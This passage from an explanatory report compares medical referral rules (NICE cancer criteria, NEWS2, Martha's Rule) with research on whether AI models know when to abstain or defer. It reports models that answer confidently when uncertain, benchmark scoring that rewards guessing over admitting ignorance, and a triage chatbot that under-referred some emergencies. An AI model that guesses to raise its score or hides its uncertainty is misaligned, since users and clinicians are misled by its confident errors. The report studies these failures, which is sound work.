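In the last row, the doctor's doubt adds nothing to the rule. A rule that caught only 40 cases, all missed by the doctor, would do slightly better, leaving 38 patients without a referral. Anyone choosing a rule should therefore count the cases it catches among those where the doctor feels sure, because the total it catches by itself can be misleading.

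A rule's misses probably won't be fully independent of the doctor's, because some cases are hard for everyone. A cancer that causes only tiredness, for example, may neither worry the doctor nor meet any criterion. A second doctor with the same training might share even more of the first doctor's misses than a rule does, as Koriat's model of confidence would predict.

### Symptoms that call for a cancer referral

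NICE's guideline on suspected cancer, NG12, lists combinations of symptoms, ages and test results that should lead a general practitioner to refer or test a patient. The 3% risk threshold comes from this guideline. For a suspicious mole, the doctor gives two points each for a change in size, an irregular shape and an irregular colour, and one point each for a diameter of at least 7 millimetres, inflammation, oozing and a change in sensation. Three points justify an urgent referral for melanoma. A mole that has grown and has an irregular outline scores four, which is enough to justify referral even if the doctor thinks it is probably harmless.

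Since 2023, NICE has relied largely on a laboratory test for traces of blood in the stool to guide referral for bowel cancer. General practitioners offer the test to patients with certain symptoms and refer those whose result is at least 10 micrograms of haemoglobin per gram. D'Souza and colleagues (2021) gave it to 9,822 English patients whose doctors had already referred them urgently. About 91% of those with bowel cancer reached the threshold, as did about one in six of those without it. That corresponds to a d′ of about 2.3, compared with 0.79 for the general practitioners who judged written descriptions of patients with possible bowel cancer. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the doctors' score measured agreement with referral guidance, not detection of cancer, but the test seems to identify cancer much better than most doctors' impressions do. Once a doctor has ordered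 the test, his beliefs about what is wrong do not affect the result.

Many of the other criteria depend on the doctor's beliefs because they cover only "unexplained" symptoms. Under NG12, a general practitioner should urgently refer anyone aged 40 or over who coughs up blood without explanation. The guideline defines an unexplained symptom as one that has not led to a diagnosis after the first assessment in primary care. Flamm had a diagnosis, so a doctor who made the same mistake today about a patient like Mrs King could look up the criterion and honestly conclude that it didn't apply to her. The same exception would excuse doctors who, as in the lung cancer experiment, put breathlessness down to chronic lung disease.

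Under NICE's rule, two or more of cough, fatigue, breathlessness, chest pain, weight loss and loss of appetite are enough for an urgent chest X-ray in a person over 40, if the symptoms are unexplained. NICE can hardly leave out the word "unexplained", because many people with long-standing bronchitis or heart failure have two of these symptoms all the time. But the exception means that a confident wrong diagnosis can stop the rule from applying as well as remove the doctor's doubt, which moves the pair towards the last row of the table.

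Doctors also often do not refer patients whose symptoms meet the criteria. Wiering and colleagues (2022) used linked English records to follow 48,715 patients who first reported one of six warning signs, such as a breast lump, blood in the urine or difficulty swallowing, in 2014 or 2015. All were at an age when guidelines recommended urgent referral for their symptom, though many came under older criteria because NG12 did not replace the previous guideline until June 2015. Only 40% got an urgent referral within two weeks, ranging from 17% for difficulty swallowing to 68% for a breast lump.

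Among the 29,045 patients whose doctors did not refer them urgently, 3.6% were diagnosed with cancer within a year. Some of those cancers may have had nothing to do with the symptom, and some doctors may have had good reasons to wait or to order a test first. Still, if the doctors had been good at identifying the patients who did not need an urgent referral, the risk in this group should have been well below 3%, the level at which NICE now recommends referral.

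### Vital signs that require a response

Hospital staff can apply a trigger without asking what the patient's illness is. NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score, which the Royal College of Physicians published in 2017, converts routine measurements of an adult patient into points. Breathing rate, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, alertness and temperature each earn between 0 and 3, and a patient who needs extra oxygen gets another 2. This patient might not look very ill:

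| Measurement | Reading | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation, breathing air | 95% | 1 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 118 | 0 |
| Pulse | 105 | 1 |
| Alertness | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.4°C | 1 |
| Total | | 5 |

At a total score of 5, the nurse must immediately inform the medical team, and a clinician skilled in acute illness should assess the patient urgently. At 7, the patient needs an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills. A doctor should also review any patient who scores 3 on a single measurement.

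A lung embolism often speeds up the pulse and breathing, but so does pneumonia. A doctor who thinks the patient has pneumonia may therefore not be surprised by these signs. The score would still bring someone else to the bedside who might disagree with the diagnosis.

Smith and colleagues (2013) tested the original NEWS on 198,755 sets of measurements from 35,585 medical admissions. It distinguished measurements that were followed within 24 hours by a cardiac arrest, an unplanned move to intensive care or a death from those that weren't, with a discrimination score of 0.87. The best score for doctors' confidence in their own answers was 0.70. The NEWS task was easier, because most hospital patients on most days are not close to death, but the score performs it well without relying on anyone to feel uncertain.

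A trigger can predict a crisis without helping to prevent it. In the MERIT trial, Hillman and colleagues (2005) tested whether a trigger of this kind helps patients. They randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce a medical emergency team and 11 to carry on as before. The trial predates NEWS and used simpler criteria. Staff were to call the team if any one sign was badly abnormal, such as a pulse above 140 or a systolic blood pressure below 90, or if they were seriously worried about a patient.

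Hospitals with the new system made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in hospitals without it. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care was 5.3 per 1,000 admissions with the system and 5.9 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

One reason is that staff often didn't call the team. Among patients who met the criteria and later had an unplanned admission to intensive care, staff had called the team for only 30%. Other possible reasons are that outcomes improved in both groups during the trial, and that the comparison hospitals already had cardiac arrest teams, which staff sometimes called to patients who hadn't arrested. In a later analysis of the trial's data, Chen and colleagues (2009) found fewer cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths where a larger share of the calls came before a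 crisis. That is what one would expect if early calls work, but the researchers did not assign early calls at random, and well-run hospitals may simply be better both at calling early and at preventing arrests and deaths.

Later research has not settled the matter. Maharaj and colleagues (2015) pooled mostly before-and-after studies and found fewer deaths and cardiac arrests in hospitals with emergency teams. A Cochrane review by McGaughey and colleagues (2021), which gave more weight to randomised trials, concluded with low certainty that these teams may make little or no difference to hospital deaths.

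Staff may recognize that a patient meets the criteria for calling for help and still not call. In *What stops hospital clinical staff from following protocols?*, Shearer and colleagues (2012) looked for patients on Australian wards whose vital signs met the criteria. About 42% of these patients had not received the required response, although most of the staff looking after them knew that the criteria applied and most were quite or very concerned. The reasons staff gave in interviews were largely social, like those of the Canadian trainees who worried about seeming less credible. With a score, staff do not have to doubt themselves before calling, but someone still has to make the call, and a nurse who expects a scolding may wait for another set of measurements.

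### Reviews that patients and families can demand

Martha Mills was 13 when she fell off her bicycle and injured her pancreas. In hospital she developed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and she died in 2021. Staff did not act on her family's concerns that she was getting worse, and a coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if they had moved her to intensive care earlier.

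The scheme named after her lets people outside the treating team start a review. NHS England's *Martha's Rule* describes its three parts. Staff ask patients at least daily how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse. Any member of staff who thinks that nobody is responding to a deteriorating patient can ask a different team for a review. Patients, families and carers can do the same by phoning a dedicated number, normally after raising their worries with the treating team. All English hospital trusts must have these arrangements in place for acute inpatients by the end of March 2027.

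Mrs King asked for another doctor while she was in hospital, and her request went to Flamm. A patient covered by Martha's Rule who was getting worse would not need his agreement to be seen by someone else. But the rule gives no general right to see a chosen specialist, and NHS England distinguishes it from a second opinion about a diagnosis, so it would have helped Mrs King mainly when her condition was getting worse.

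Between September 2024 and May 2026, hospitals recorded 16,160 Martha's Rule calls, 72% of them through the route for families and carers. Reviewers judged that 4,986 calls (31%) concerned acute deterioration. Of these, 2,965 led to a change in treatment, including 664 in which the patient moved to intensive care, a specialist or another higher level of care. Healthcare Today's *Martha's Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports that the total had passed 19,000 by July 2026, with a record 1,678 calls that month. That is about one call for every 1,000 hospital admissions in England, far below the rate at which staff called emergency teams in the MERIT trial, though some hospitals were still introducing the scheme.

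The overlap with early warning scores bears most directly on common-cause failure. From June 2025 to May 2026, 82% of the calls for acute deterioration were about patients whose score would not have triggered a review. Of those calls, 14% led to a move to higher-level care and 55% to some other change in treatment.

People use Martha's Rule when they think nobody is responding, so patients whose score has already brought help seldom need it. The 82% therefore can't be read as the share of all deteriorating patients that early warning scores miss. Suppose that 100 patients deteriorate, the score triggers for 70, and staff respond to 60 of those. That leaves 40 without help, 30 of whom never reached the trigger. If families call about these 40 at random, 75% of their calls will concern patients whom the score missed, although it flagged 70 of the original 100. The real figure shows that callers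 and scores pick out largely different patients, which is why a second trigger is useful, but it is weak evidence of how good the score is.

The remaining calls point to the problem that Shearer found. NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* counts 439 calls over ten months about patients whose last recorded score was already high enough to trigger a review. A relative, patient or member of staff still thought it necessary to call, and in 90 of these cases the patient then moved to a higher level of care.

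Staff calls concerned acute deterioration 60% of the time, compared with 29% for families and 20% for patients. Nurses and doctors presumably recognise deterioration more reliably, and may not call until they are fairly sure. Staff had made 1,937 calls by March 2026, which suggests that some clinicians had noticed a problem and could not get their own team to act. Martha's parents, quoted in NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026), regard such calls as evidence of hierarchy and of "some doctors' resistance to being challenged".

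None of these numbers shows how many lives the scheme has saved, because hospitals have no comparison group and some patients would have got the same treatment a few hours later without a call. NHS England advises caution in comparing the scheme with early warning scores. The NIHR Patient Safety Research Collaborations' *National Martha’s Rule Summative Evaluation*, now under way, treats it as an open question whether the rule reduces deterioration across all groups of patients.

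The trigger also depends on a patient who is well enough to phone or a visitor who knows the number exists. An earlier evaluation, the NIHR Policy Research Unit in Quality, Safety and Outcomes' *Martha's Rule in Action* (2026), combined case studies at three hospital trusts with a public survey and a review of existing evidence. Of 2,047 people surveyed in September 2025, 32% had heard of the rule, and those with a higher education were four times as likely to know about it. The evaluation also found barriers for isolated patients, people with cognitive impairments, people who struggle with the language and young people without a guardian. Hospitals recorded 323 deterioration calls about people aged 18 or under up to March 2026, and the patients themselves made none of them, so a child whose parents cannot visit has to rely on the staff.

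There may be less inequality in who calls than in who knows about the service. Patients from the most deprived group made up 26.1% of deterioration calls and those from the least deprived 14.5%, though poorer people also tend to need more hospital care. The daily question about how patients feel could reach people who would never phone a helpline. It prompted 448 of the deterioration calls in the ten months to March 2026, and 80% of those led to a change in treatment or a move to higher-level care.

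As more people learn of the number, more of them call it about things other than a patient's deterioration. Healthwatch Swindon's *Martha's Rule* found that many respondents confused the rule with services such as PALS, which deals with patients' questions and complaints. In Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026), an anonymous nurse whose hospital had run a similar helpline for six years recalls five to ten calls a month, mostly from people with real worries about a patient's condition. The nurse now reports more and more calls about complaints and waiting times. Such calls take up critical care staff's time, but many calls unrelated to deterioration are still useful. By May 2026, NHS England had counted 4,208 that resolved clinical concerns such as delayed medication or investigations.

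The government is extending Martha's Rule to maternity and neonatal wards anyway, after a review in Nottingham found that staff had ignored women or dismissed their complaints (Department of Health and Social Care, *Martha's Rule extended to all maternity services*, 2026). Emergency departments are to follow by March 2028. A six-month pilot in seven trusts produced only 69 calls, some of which led to urgent surgery or intensive care.

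### What the rules leave to judgement

A referral rule covers only the situations its writer foresaw. NEWS2 is unsuitable for children under 16 and for pregnant women, whose normal readings differ. It would not have helped Larsen either, because his splintered wrist could heal out of shape without affecting his pulse. A specialist society could write a criterion for splintered wrists, and perhaps should. But general practitioners may see any of thousands of rarer conditions, and no doctor could keep track of a separate rule for each.

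Some rules include judgement among their criteria to cover cases that nobody foresaw. Staff in the MERIT hospitals could call the emergency team about any patient who seriously worried them. English clinics for people with vague symptoms of possible cancer accept referrals based on a general practitioner's "gut feeling", provided that the doctor explains it. However, these provisions again depend on the doctor's doubt.

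Rules also add needless referrals. If the rule in the table refers 10% of the 900 manageable patients, independently of the doctor, needless referrals rise from 90 to 171. The extra patients would join an already long queue. The Independent reports that general practitioners in England made 264,388 urgent cancer referrals in August 2025, and that only 52.7% of the patients who turned out to have cancer learned this within 28 days. On a hospital ward, staff who have answered many false alarms may begin to respond more slowly.

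A rule can also weaken judgement in a less visible way. A doctor with a vague worry about a patient may see a NEWS2 score of 2 and stop worrying. Suppose the general practitioner in the example comes to trust the rule so much that she acts on only half of her useful doubts and refers 11 hard cases herself instead of 22. If the rule's referrals remain independent of hers, the two together miss 36 cases, compared with 31 before. That is still far fewer than the 78 she missed alone, but she has given up part of the benefit for no good reason.

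Hospitals and practices can avoid much of this loss by letting a rule add referrals but never block them. A worried doctor's request would then not be refused because of a low score, and a high score would lead to a review even if the doctor felt confident. Doctors must be able to make exceptions, for example when a dying patient has chosen comfort over intensive care. A colleague could check the recorded reason for each exception, which is easier than looking for patients nobody had doubts about.

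## How well AI models know what they do not know

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will answer almost any medical question, including many that it gets wrong. If people rely on it not to answer questions that are beyond it, it needs much the same abilities as a doctor deciding whether to refer. Its confidence should match how often it is right (calibration) and should be lower when it is wrong than when it is right (discrimination). It should also act on low confidence, usually by declining to answer (abstention).

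Models are easier to test than doctors in some ways. Researchers can give a model thousands of questions, repeat a question without the model remembering its first attempt, and often directly read the probabilities it assigns to possible answers.

### How researchers obtain a model's confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In a multiple-choice test, researchers can read off the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. If B has a probability of 80%, the model's confidence in B is 80%.

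This works less well when the model answers in its own words. Tang and Chen (2026) explain in *OmniMed-Jev* that the probability then applies to the next token rather than the decision. A model might split its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" and appear unsure of both, although they are the same diagnosis.

Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with any chatbot, but the model generates the number as it does any other text, and the number can change with the wording of the question. They can instead ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the model gives each answer. If it answers "embolism" seven times out of ten, its confidence in embolism is taken to be 70%. Repetition takes more computing, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain.

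The method used to measure a model's confidence can greatly affect how well calibrated it appears. Tang and Chen trained one version of a medical image model to assign a probability to each option on a list, and another to write its answers as text. The first version's calibration error was up to ten times smaller, though the two were about equally accurate on most tasks. The first version also got more detailed training signals, so the answer format may not explain the whole improvement. Still, the way confidence is measured may partly explain why some models seem badly calibrated.

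### How researchers score abstention

A common way to score abstention is to rank a model's answers by confidence, remove the least confident ones, and plot accuracy on the rest against the share of questions answered. Suppose two models each get 70 of 100 questions right, but only one has confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones:

| Share of questions answered | Accuracy if confidence is informative | Accuracy if confidence is uninformative |
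|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 80% | 70% |
| 50% | 90% | 70% |

The shape of this curve depends only on discrimination, because adding ten points to every confidence rating would not change the ranking of the answers. As with doctors, calibration matters when the model must apply a fixed threshold.

On the same graph, Friedman's faculty internists would be at about 67% accuracy with 40% of cases answered.

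### Results up to 2025

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports that an early study by Kadavath and colleagues, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), found that larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and could evaluate their own answers.

Further training can make a well-calibrated model less so. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's results for its model GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after pretraining, in which it learned to predict text, but less so after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the answers they prefer.

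Griot and colleagues (2025) were more pessimistic about medicine, concluding that the models they tested lacked the self-monitoring that reliable medical reasoning requires. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) describes their test, MetaMedQA, which checked whether models noticed that the right answer was missing from the options or that a question was unanswerable. Models that did well on standard medical questions could still fail to recognise these cases, or gaps in their own knowledge.

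### Medical questions with an option to abstain

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested whether models abstain when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. They took 1,007 questions based on medical licensing examinations and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical reasoning questions. Each question came in four versions: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one with a key fact removed, and one with both changes. The models included four from OpenAI (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) and open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Llama, Phi, Qwen and Gemma families.

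The table shows results for five of the models on the AMBOSS questions when they were given no worked examples or instructions to reason step by step. Accuracy on answered questions is calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Accuracy when it must answer | Share answered when it may abstain | Accuracy on those answered | Share answered when a key fact is also missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
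| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 100% | 74% | 100% |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 99% | 56% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 54% | 86% | 56% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45% | 63% | 54% | 55% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 22% | 63% | 23% | 64% |

Of these five, only Qwen2.5-7B became much more accurate by abstaining. If the option to abstain didn't otherwise change its answers, it would have been right on about 30% of the questions it declined, compared with 54% of those it answered. That corresponds to a discrimination score of about 0.61, close to the 0.62 for the residents in Friedman's experiment. The much smaller Qwen3-0.6B abstained just as often, but it would have done almost as well on the questions it declined as on those it answered.

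Removing a key fact had surprisingly little effect on the models' willingness to answer. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76% to 60% without the fact, yet it never abstained. None of the four OpenAI models abstained in any condition, which may partly be a measurement problem. When told to reason step by step, GPT-4.1 nano scored 21%, barely above chance, compared with 45% without that instruction, so there may have been an error in recording its answers.

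Machcha and colleagues also had people judge whether abstaining was medically appropriate for 49 questions with a fact removed. It was appropriate for 38. A Qwen model abstained on five of those 38 (13%) and on two of the 11 for which abstaining was inappropriate (18%). The researchers correctly conclude that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily, but it abstained only seven times in total, and there is no sign that it abstained more often when abstaining was appropriate.

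The researchers also measured uncertainty with a method called conformal prediction. For each question, they listed every option the model gave a high enough probability, setting the cutoff so that the list should contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. A longer list means more uncertainty. When a key fact was missing, GPT-4.1's average list grew from 2.4 options to 3.3.

This could be a sign that the model was uncertain but didn't act on it, though the evidence is weak. The researchers seem to have set the cutoff separately for each version of the test. If so, a drop in accuracy would lengthen the lists even if the model's probabilities stayed the same. Machcha and colleagues report that offering an option to abstain raised uncertainty much more than removing information did. Some of that increase probably came from having one more option to list.

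Asking models to reason step by step made almost no difference to how often they abstained, and Qwen abstained slightly less often in its "thinking" mode. But the step-by-step prompt also told models that they only needed to output the chosen option, so they may have done little extra reasoning.

### A model that reports doubt when asked

Nazzal tested GPT-4.1 nano too, and got much better results. The test used 45 invented patients whose cognitive problems could have come from either Alzheimer's disease or depression. The evidence ranged from strong to evenly balanced, and the descriptions were clear, conflicting or incomplete. Each patient appeared in three differently worded prompts, making 135 trials. The model had to choose a diagnosis, rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and indicate whether it needed more information.

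In the 108 trials that had a right answer, the model chose it 93.5% of the time with an average confidence of 78%, so it was underconfident. Its discrimination score was about 0.87. Its confidence was lower when information was missing, and in all 27 trials with balanced evidence it indicated that more evidence was needed.

That is well above the best score for doctors (0.70), but Nazzal's task was much easier because it had only two possible answers, and Nazzal had made some cases obvious and others nearly impossible to decide. The score is also based on only seven errors.

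Five of the model's seven errors came from a group of three patients who had moderate signs of Alzheimer's disease mixed with signs of depression. The model got only 44% of the trials on these patients right, but its average confidence was 73%. Across the whole test, missing information lowered its confidence, but conflicting evidence had little effect. A supervisor who saw only the overall figures would think the model too cautious and might miss that it was overconfident about these patients.

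Nazzal ran the same test on four other OpenAI models:

| Model | Accuracy | Errors in 108 trials | Discrimination score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% | 4 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5 nano | 71% | 31 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 6 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 0 | Undefined |

Nazzal concludes that newer or stronger models don't necessarily have better discrimination. That is a reasonable warning, but with four to seven errors per model, the order of GPT-5, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini could be due to chance. GPT-5.5 made no errors, so its discrimination couldn't be measured. But its average confidence was only 79%, so if it had been told to answer only when at least 80% sure, it would probably have declined many questions it answered correctly.

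GPT-4.1 nano asked for more information in every balanced case in Nazzal's test but never abstained in the test by Machcha and colleagues. Recording errors may explain some of the difference, but the tasks also differed. In Nazzal's test, the model could give a diagnosis and also report its doubt. In the test by Machcha and colleagues, abstaining meant giving up the chance of a correct answer, and the basic prompt told the model to make its "best effort" to select the correct option.

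The missing information may also have been easier to notice in Nazzal's test, because the material for the invented patients included cues that something was missing. Machcha and colleagues had a model rewrite the question without the key fact. To notice the gap, a reader has to know what a complete question would contain, just as a doctor has to know which test nobody has ordered.

### Why training rewards guessing

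Kalai and colleagues offer a more general explanation of why models answer when they should abstain. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. The disagreement among its answers was a good sign that it didn't know.

Kalai and colleagues begin their account with pretraining. Unlike spelling, birthdays follow no pattern that a model can learn, so it can give one reliably only if it has seen it. Alan Turing found that the share of a sample made up of items that appear only once is a good estimate of how much remains unseen. Kalai and colleagues use this idea to show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result holds for models that are well calibrated in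 a particular sense, which standard pretraining encourages.

Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know. But developers want high scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, and most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for that answer.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets about ten more right and scores about 70. The second model ranks higher even though it gives about 30 wrong answers and the first gives none.

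Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. A right answer would earn one point, abstaining would earn zero, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence the model should have before it answers. If its chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) Abstaining scores zero in both columns of this table:

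| Chance of being right | Expected score for answering, no penalty | Expected score for answering, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.90 | +0.60 |
| 75% | +0.75 | 0 |
| 60% | +0.60 | −0.60 |
| 10% | +0.10 | −2.60 |

When wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing raises a model's expected score even if the chance of being right is only 10%. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the model that guesses on 40 questions would lose 90 points for its 30 mistakes and finish with −20, while the model that abstains would keep its 60.

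Machcha's prompts mentioned no penalty for wrong answers, so a model trying to maximise its score had no reason to abstain. The results are therefore better evidence of what models do by default than of what they would do if told that wrong answers would be penalised.

There is some disagreement about whether better incentives could stop models from giving false answers entirely. *The System Hallucination Scale* describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid false answers on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a model could avoid them by answering only from a fixed database and a calculator, and otherwise saying that it doesn't know. Such a model would be of limited use, but it shows that a system can be ignorant of many things without making false statements.

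The theory explains why guessing raises a model's score, but Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under the new scoring to see whether it would abstain at the right times. A penalty for wrong answers also works only if the model's confidence is accurate. A model that assigns 95% confidence to a false answer will give it under either scoring system.

### What models learn when trained to predict their own accuracy

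Developers might try to fix this by training models to judge their own chances of answering correctly. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) trained ten fairly small open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Phi and Mistral families to predict, before answering, how likely they were to choose the correct option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from topics or categories left out of the training.

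Before training, the models' confidence percentages were almost unrelated to their accuracy (correlation 0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, but the researchers measured confidence from the models' internal activity instead of asking for a percentage.

This is a large improvement, but the trained confidence often reflected something other than accuracy. Yax and colleagues compared it with the model's output consistency, or how strongly its probabilities favour one option. They calculate this as

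consistency = 1 − H / log M

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy, a measure of how widely the probabilities are spread. If a model gives all options the same probability, its consistency is 0. If it puts everything on one option, its consistency is 1, whether or not that option is correct. A model that gives 97% to a wrong answer and 1% to each of three others, including the right one, has a consistency of 0.88 but only a 1% chance of being right.

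On the medical questions, the trained confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It was often highly confident when it repeatedly chose the same wrong answer. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, its confidence correlated at 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

Models trained on arithmetic went back to following consistency when Yax and colleagues tested them on science or medicine. The researchers attribute this to two things the models learned. They learned from the training questions which kinds they tend to get right, which helps only with similar questions. They also learned to use how concentrated their own probabilities are, a measure that is available for any question but can't distinguish a firm false belief from a firm true one.

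Human confidence works in much the same way in Koriat's model.

The near-zero correlation before training seems to conflict with Nazzal's results, where an untrained model's stated confidence was informative, but Yax and colleagues tested recall of facts, while Nazzal's prompts contained the evidence for each diagnosis. Weak evidence in a prompt is probably easier for a model to detect than a false belief learned in training. The studies also used different models, and those in Yax's study had to state their confidence before answering.

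One way around the problem is to check the model's knowledge against an outside source. In *KnowGuard*, Dang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a model play a doctor who starts with a patient's age, sex and main complaint. After each reply, the model had to either diagnose the patient or ask another question. Their system, also called KnowGuard, searched a network of about 22,000 medical concepts drawn from World Health Organization guidelines and showed the model the most relevant evidence before it decided.

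Dang and colleagues report that diagnostic accuracy improved by 3.93% over the best existing methods, with about seven fewer rounds of conversation on average. The model still enforces its own limit, because it decides when to stop. But guidelines are less likely to contain the particular error that makes the model confident.

### Evidence on newer models

The medical studies of 2026 did not test the strongest models available at the end of that year. The newest model Nazzal tested was GPT-5.5, and the other two studies mostly used older or much smaller models. The studies' scores are therefore a poor guide to how well the latest models monitor themselves, though Kalai's argument about incentives applies to any model trained to do well on tests that reward guessing.

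Newer models still have limits to recognise, at least in other kinds of work. The research group Epoch AI gave models some of its own regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, including the two ranked highest on Epoch AI's own index of AI capabilities, met the standard for employees.

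These results measure the quality of the models' work, not whether the models could identify where it fell short. A model that scored 65% could recognize when to hand a task to a person if it could identify exactly which parts of its work were weak, but not if it was confident in all of it.

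## AI systems that must decide for themselves when to hand over

Deferral means handing a case to a human or another system. When a model defers in clinical use, somebody has to take over the patient, whereas an examination question it declines can simply be left unanswered. The handover can go wrong even if the model was right to defer, for example because the person who receives the case misunderstands why it was handed over. Studies in 2025 and 2026 began to test this with realistic cases, practising clinicians and real patients.

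### Emergencies put to ChatGPT Health

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature of its chatbot for health questions. It is partly meant to recommend how soon a user should see a clinician, so in an emergency it should hand the user over at once. Within weeks, OpenAI reported that about 40 million people were using it daily, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

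Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested the tool within days of its launch. They wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added test results or examination findings. They then varied details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had played down the symptoms, which gave 960 prompts. For each prompt, the tool had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now. Three physicians had already agreed on the right answers.

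Four of the 60 written cases were clear emergencies. In 33 of its 64 answers to these cases (52%), the tool recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. But the four covered only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, and the tool got all 128 answers right. Pooling the two tests gives 33 errors in 192 answers, or 17%. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the tool misses emergencies in general.

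The tool's explanations suggest where it went wrong. In one asthma case, it described the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor ventilation, then played this down because the patient could still speak in full sentences. A doctor who reasoned like this would have noticed the problem but set the threshold for referral too high.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, attribute much of the result to how the questions were asked. The original prompt required a single-letter answer and barred the tool from asking the patient anything. The researchers gave the same cases to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, first with the original prompt and then in a patient's own words, letting the models answer freely. The table shows how many answers fell short of "go to the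 emergency department now". Two AI judges classified the free answers, and the table gives both counts where the judges disagreed.

| Case | ChatGPT Health, of 16 | Six other models, original prompt, of 12 | Six other models, free answers, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 | 8 | 12 |
| Asthma, with test results | 13 | 0 | 4 or 5 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 | 0 | 6 or 9 |
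| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The scoring made the free answers look worse than they were. They typically told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. The judges had to ignore such conditions and score only the main recommendation. A physician who reviewed a sample of answers rated 20 of 23 as safe, and doubted that the asthma patient needed to go to the emergency department.

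An OpenAI spokesperson made a similar objection, telling DHInsights that the tool is meant for conversations in which users answer follow-up questions. The researchers replied that a tool that misses emergencies in clearly written cases is unlikely to do better with a patient's incomplete account. A good follow-up question can bring out a missing fact, but only if the patient stays to answer it. Either side could be right, because neither study let the conversation continue.

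Somewhat newer models still make these mistakes. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 answers about high-risk breathing problems, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11.

### A clinic where a physician watched every chat

Google's AMIE interviews patients by text and suggests possible diagnoses. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested it at a Boston primary care practice, where 100 patients chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. The analysis covered the 98 who kept their appointments. A physician watched every chat on a shared screen and had to step in if anyone seemed at immediate risk of harm, if the AI was distressing the patient, if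 the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop.

The physicians never had to stop any of the 100 chats. They spoke up three times, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once because AMIE had referred to a past operation as if it were still to come. The true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%, because at that rate 100 chats would pass without a stop about one time in 20.

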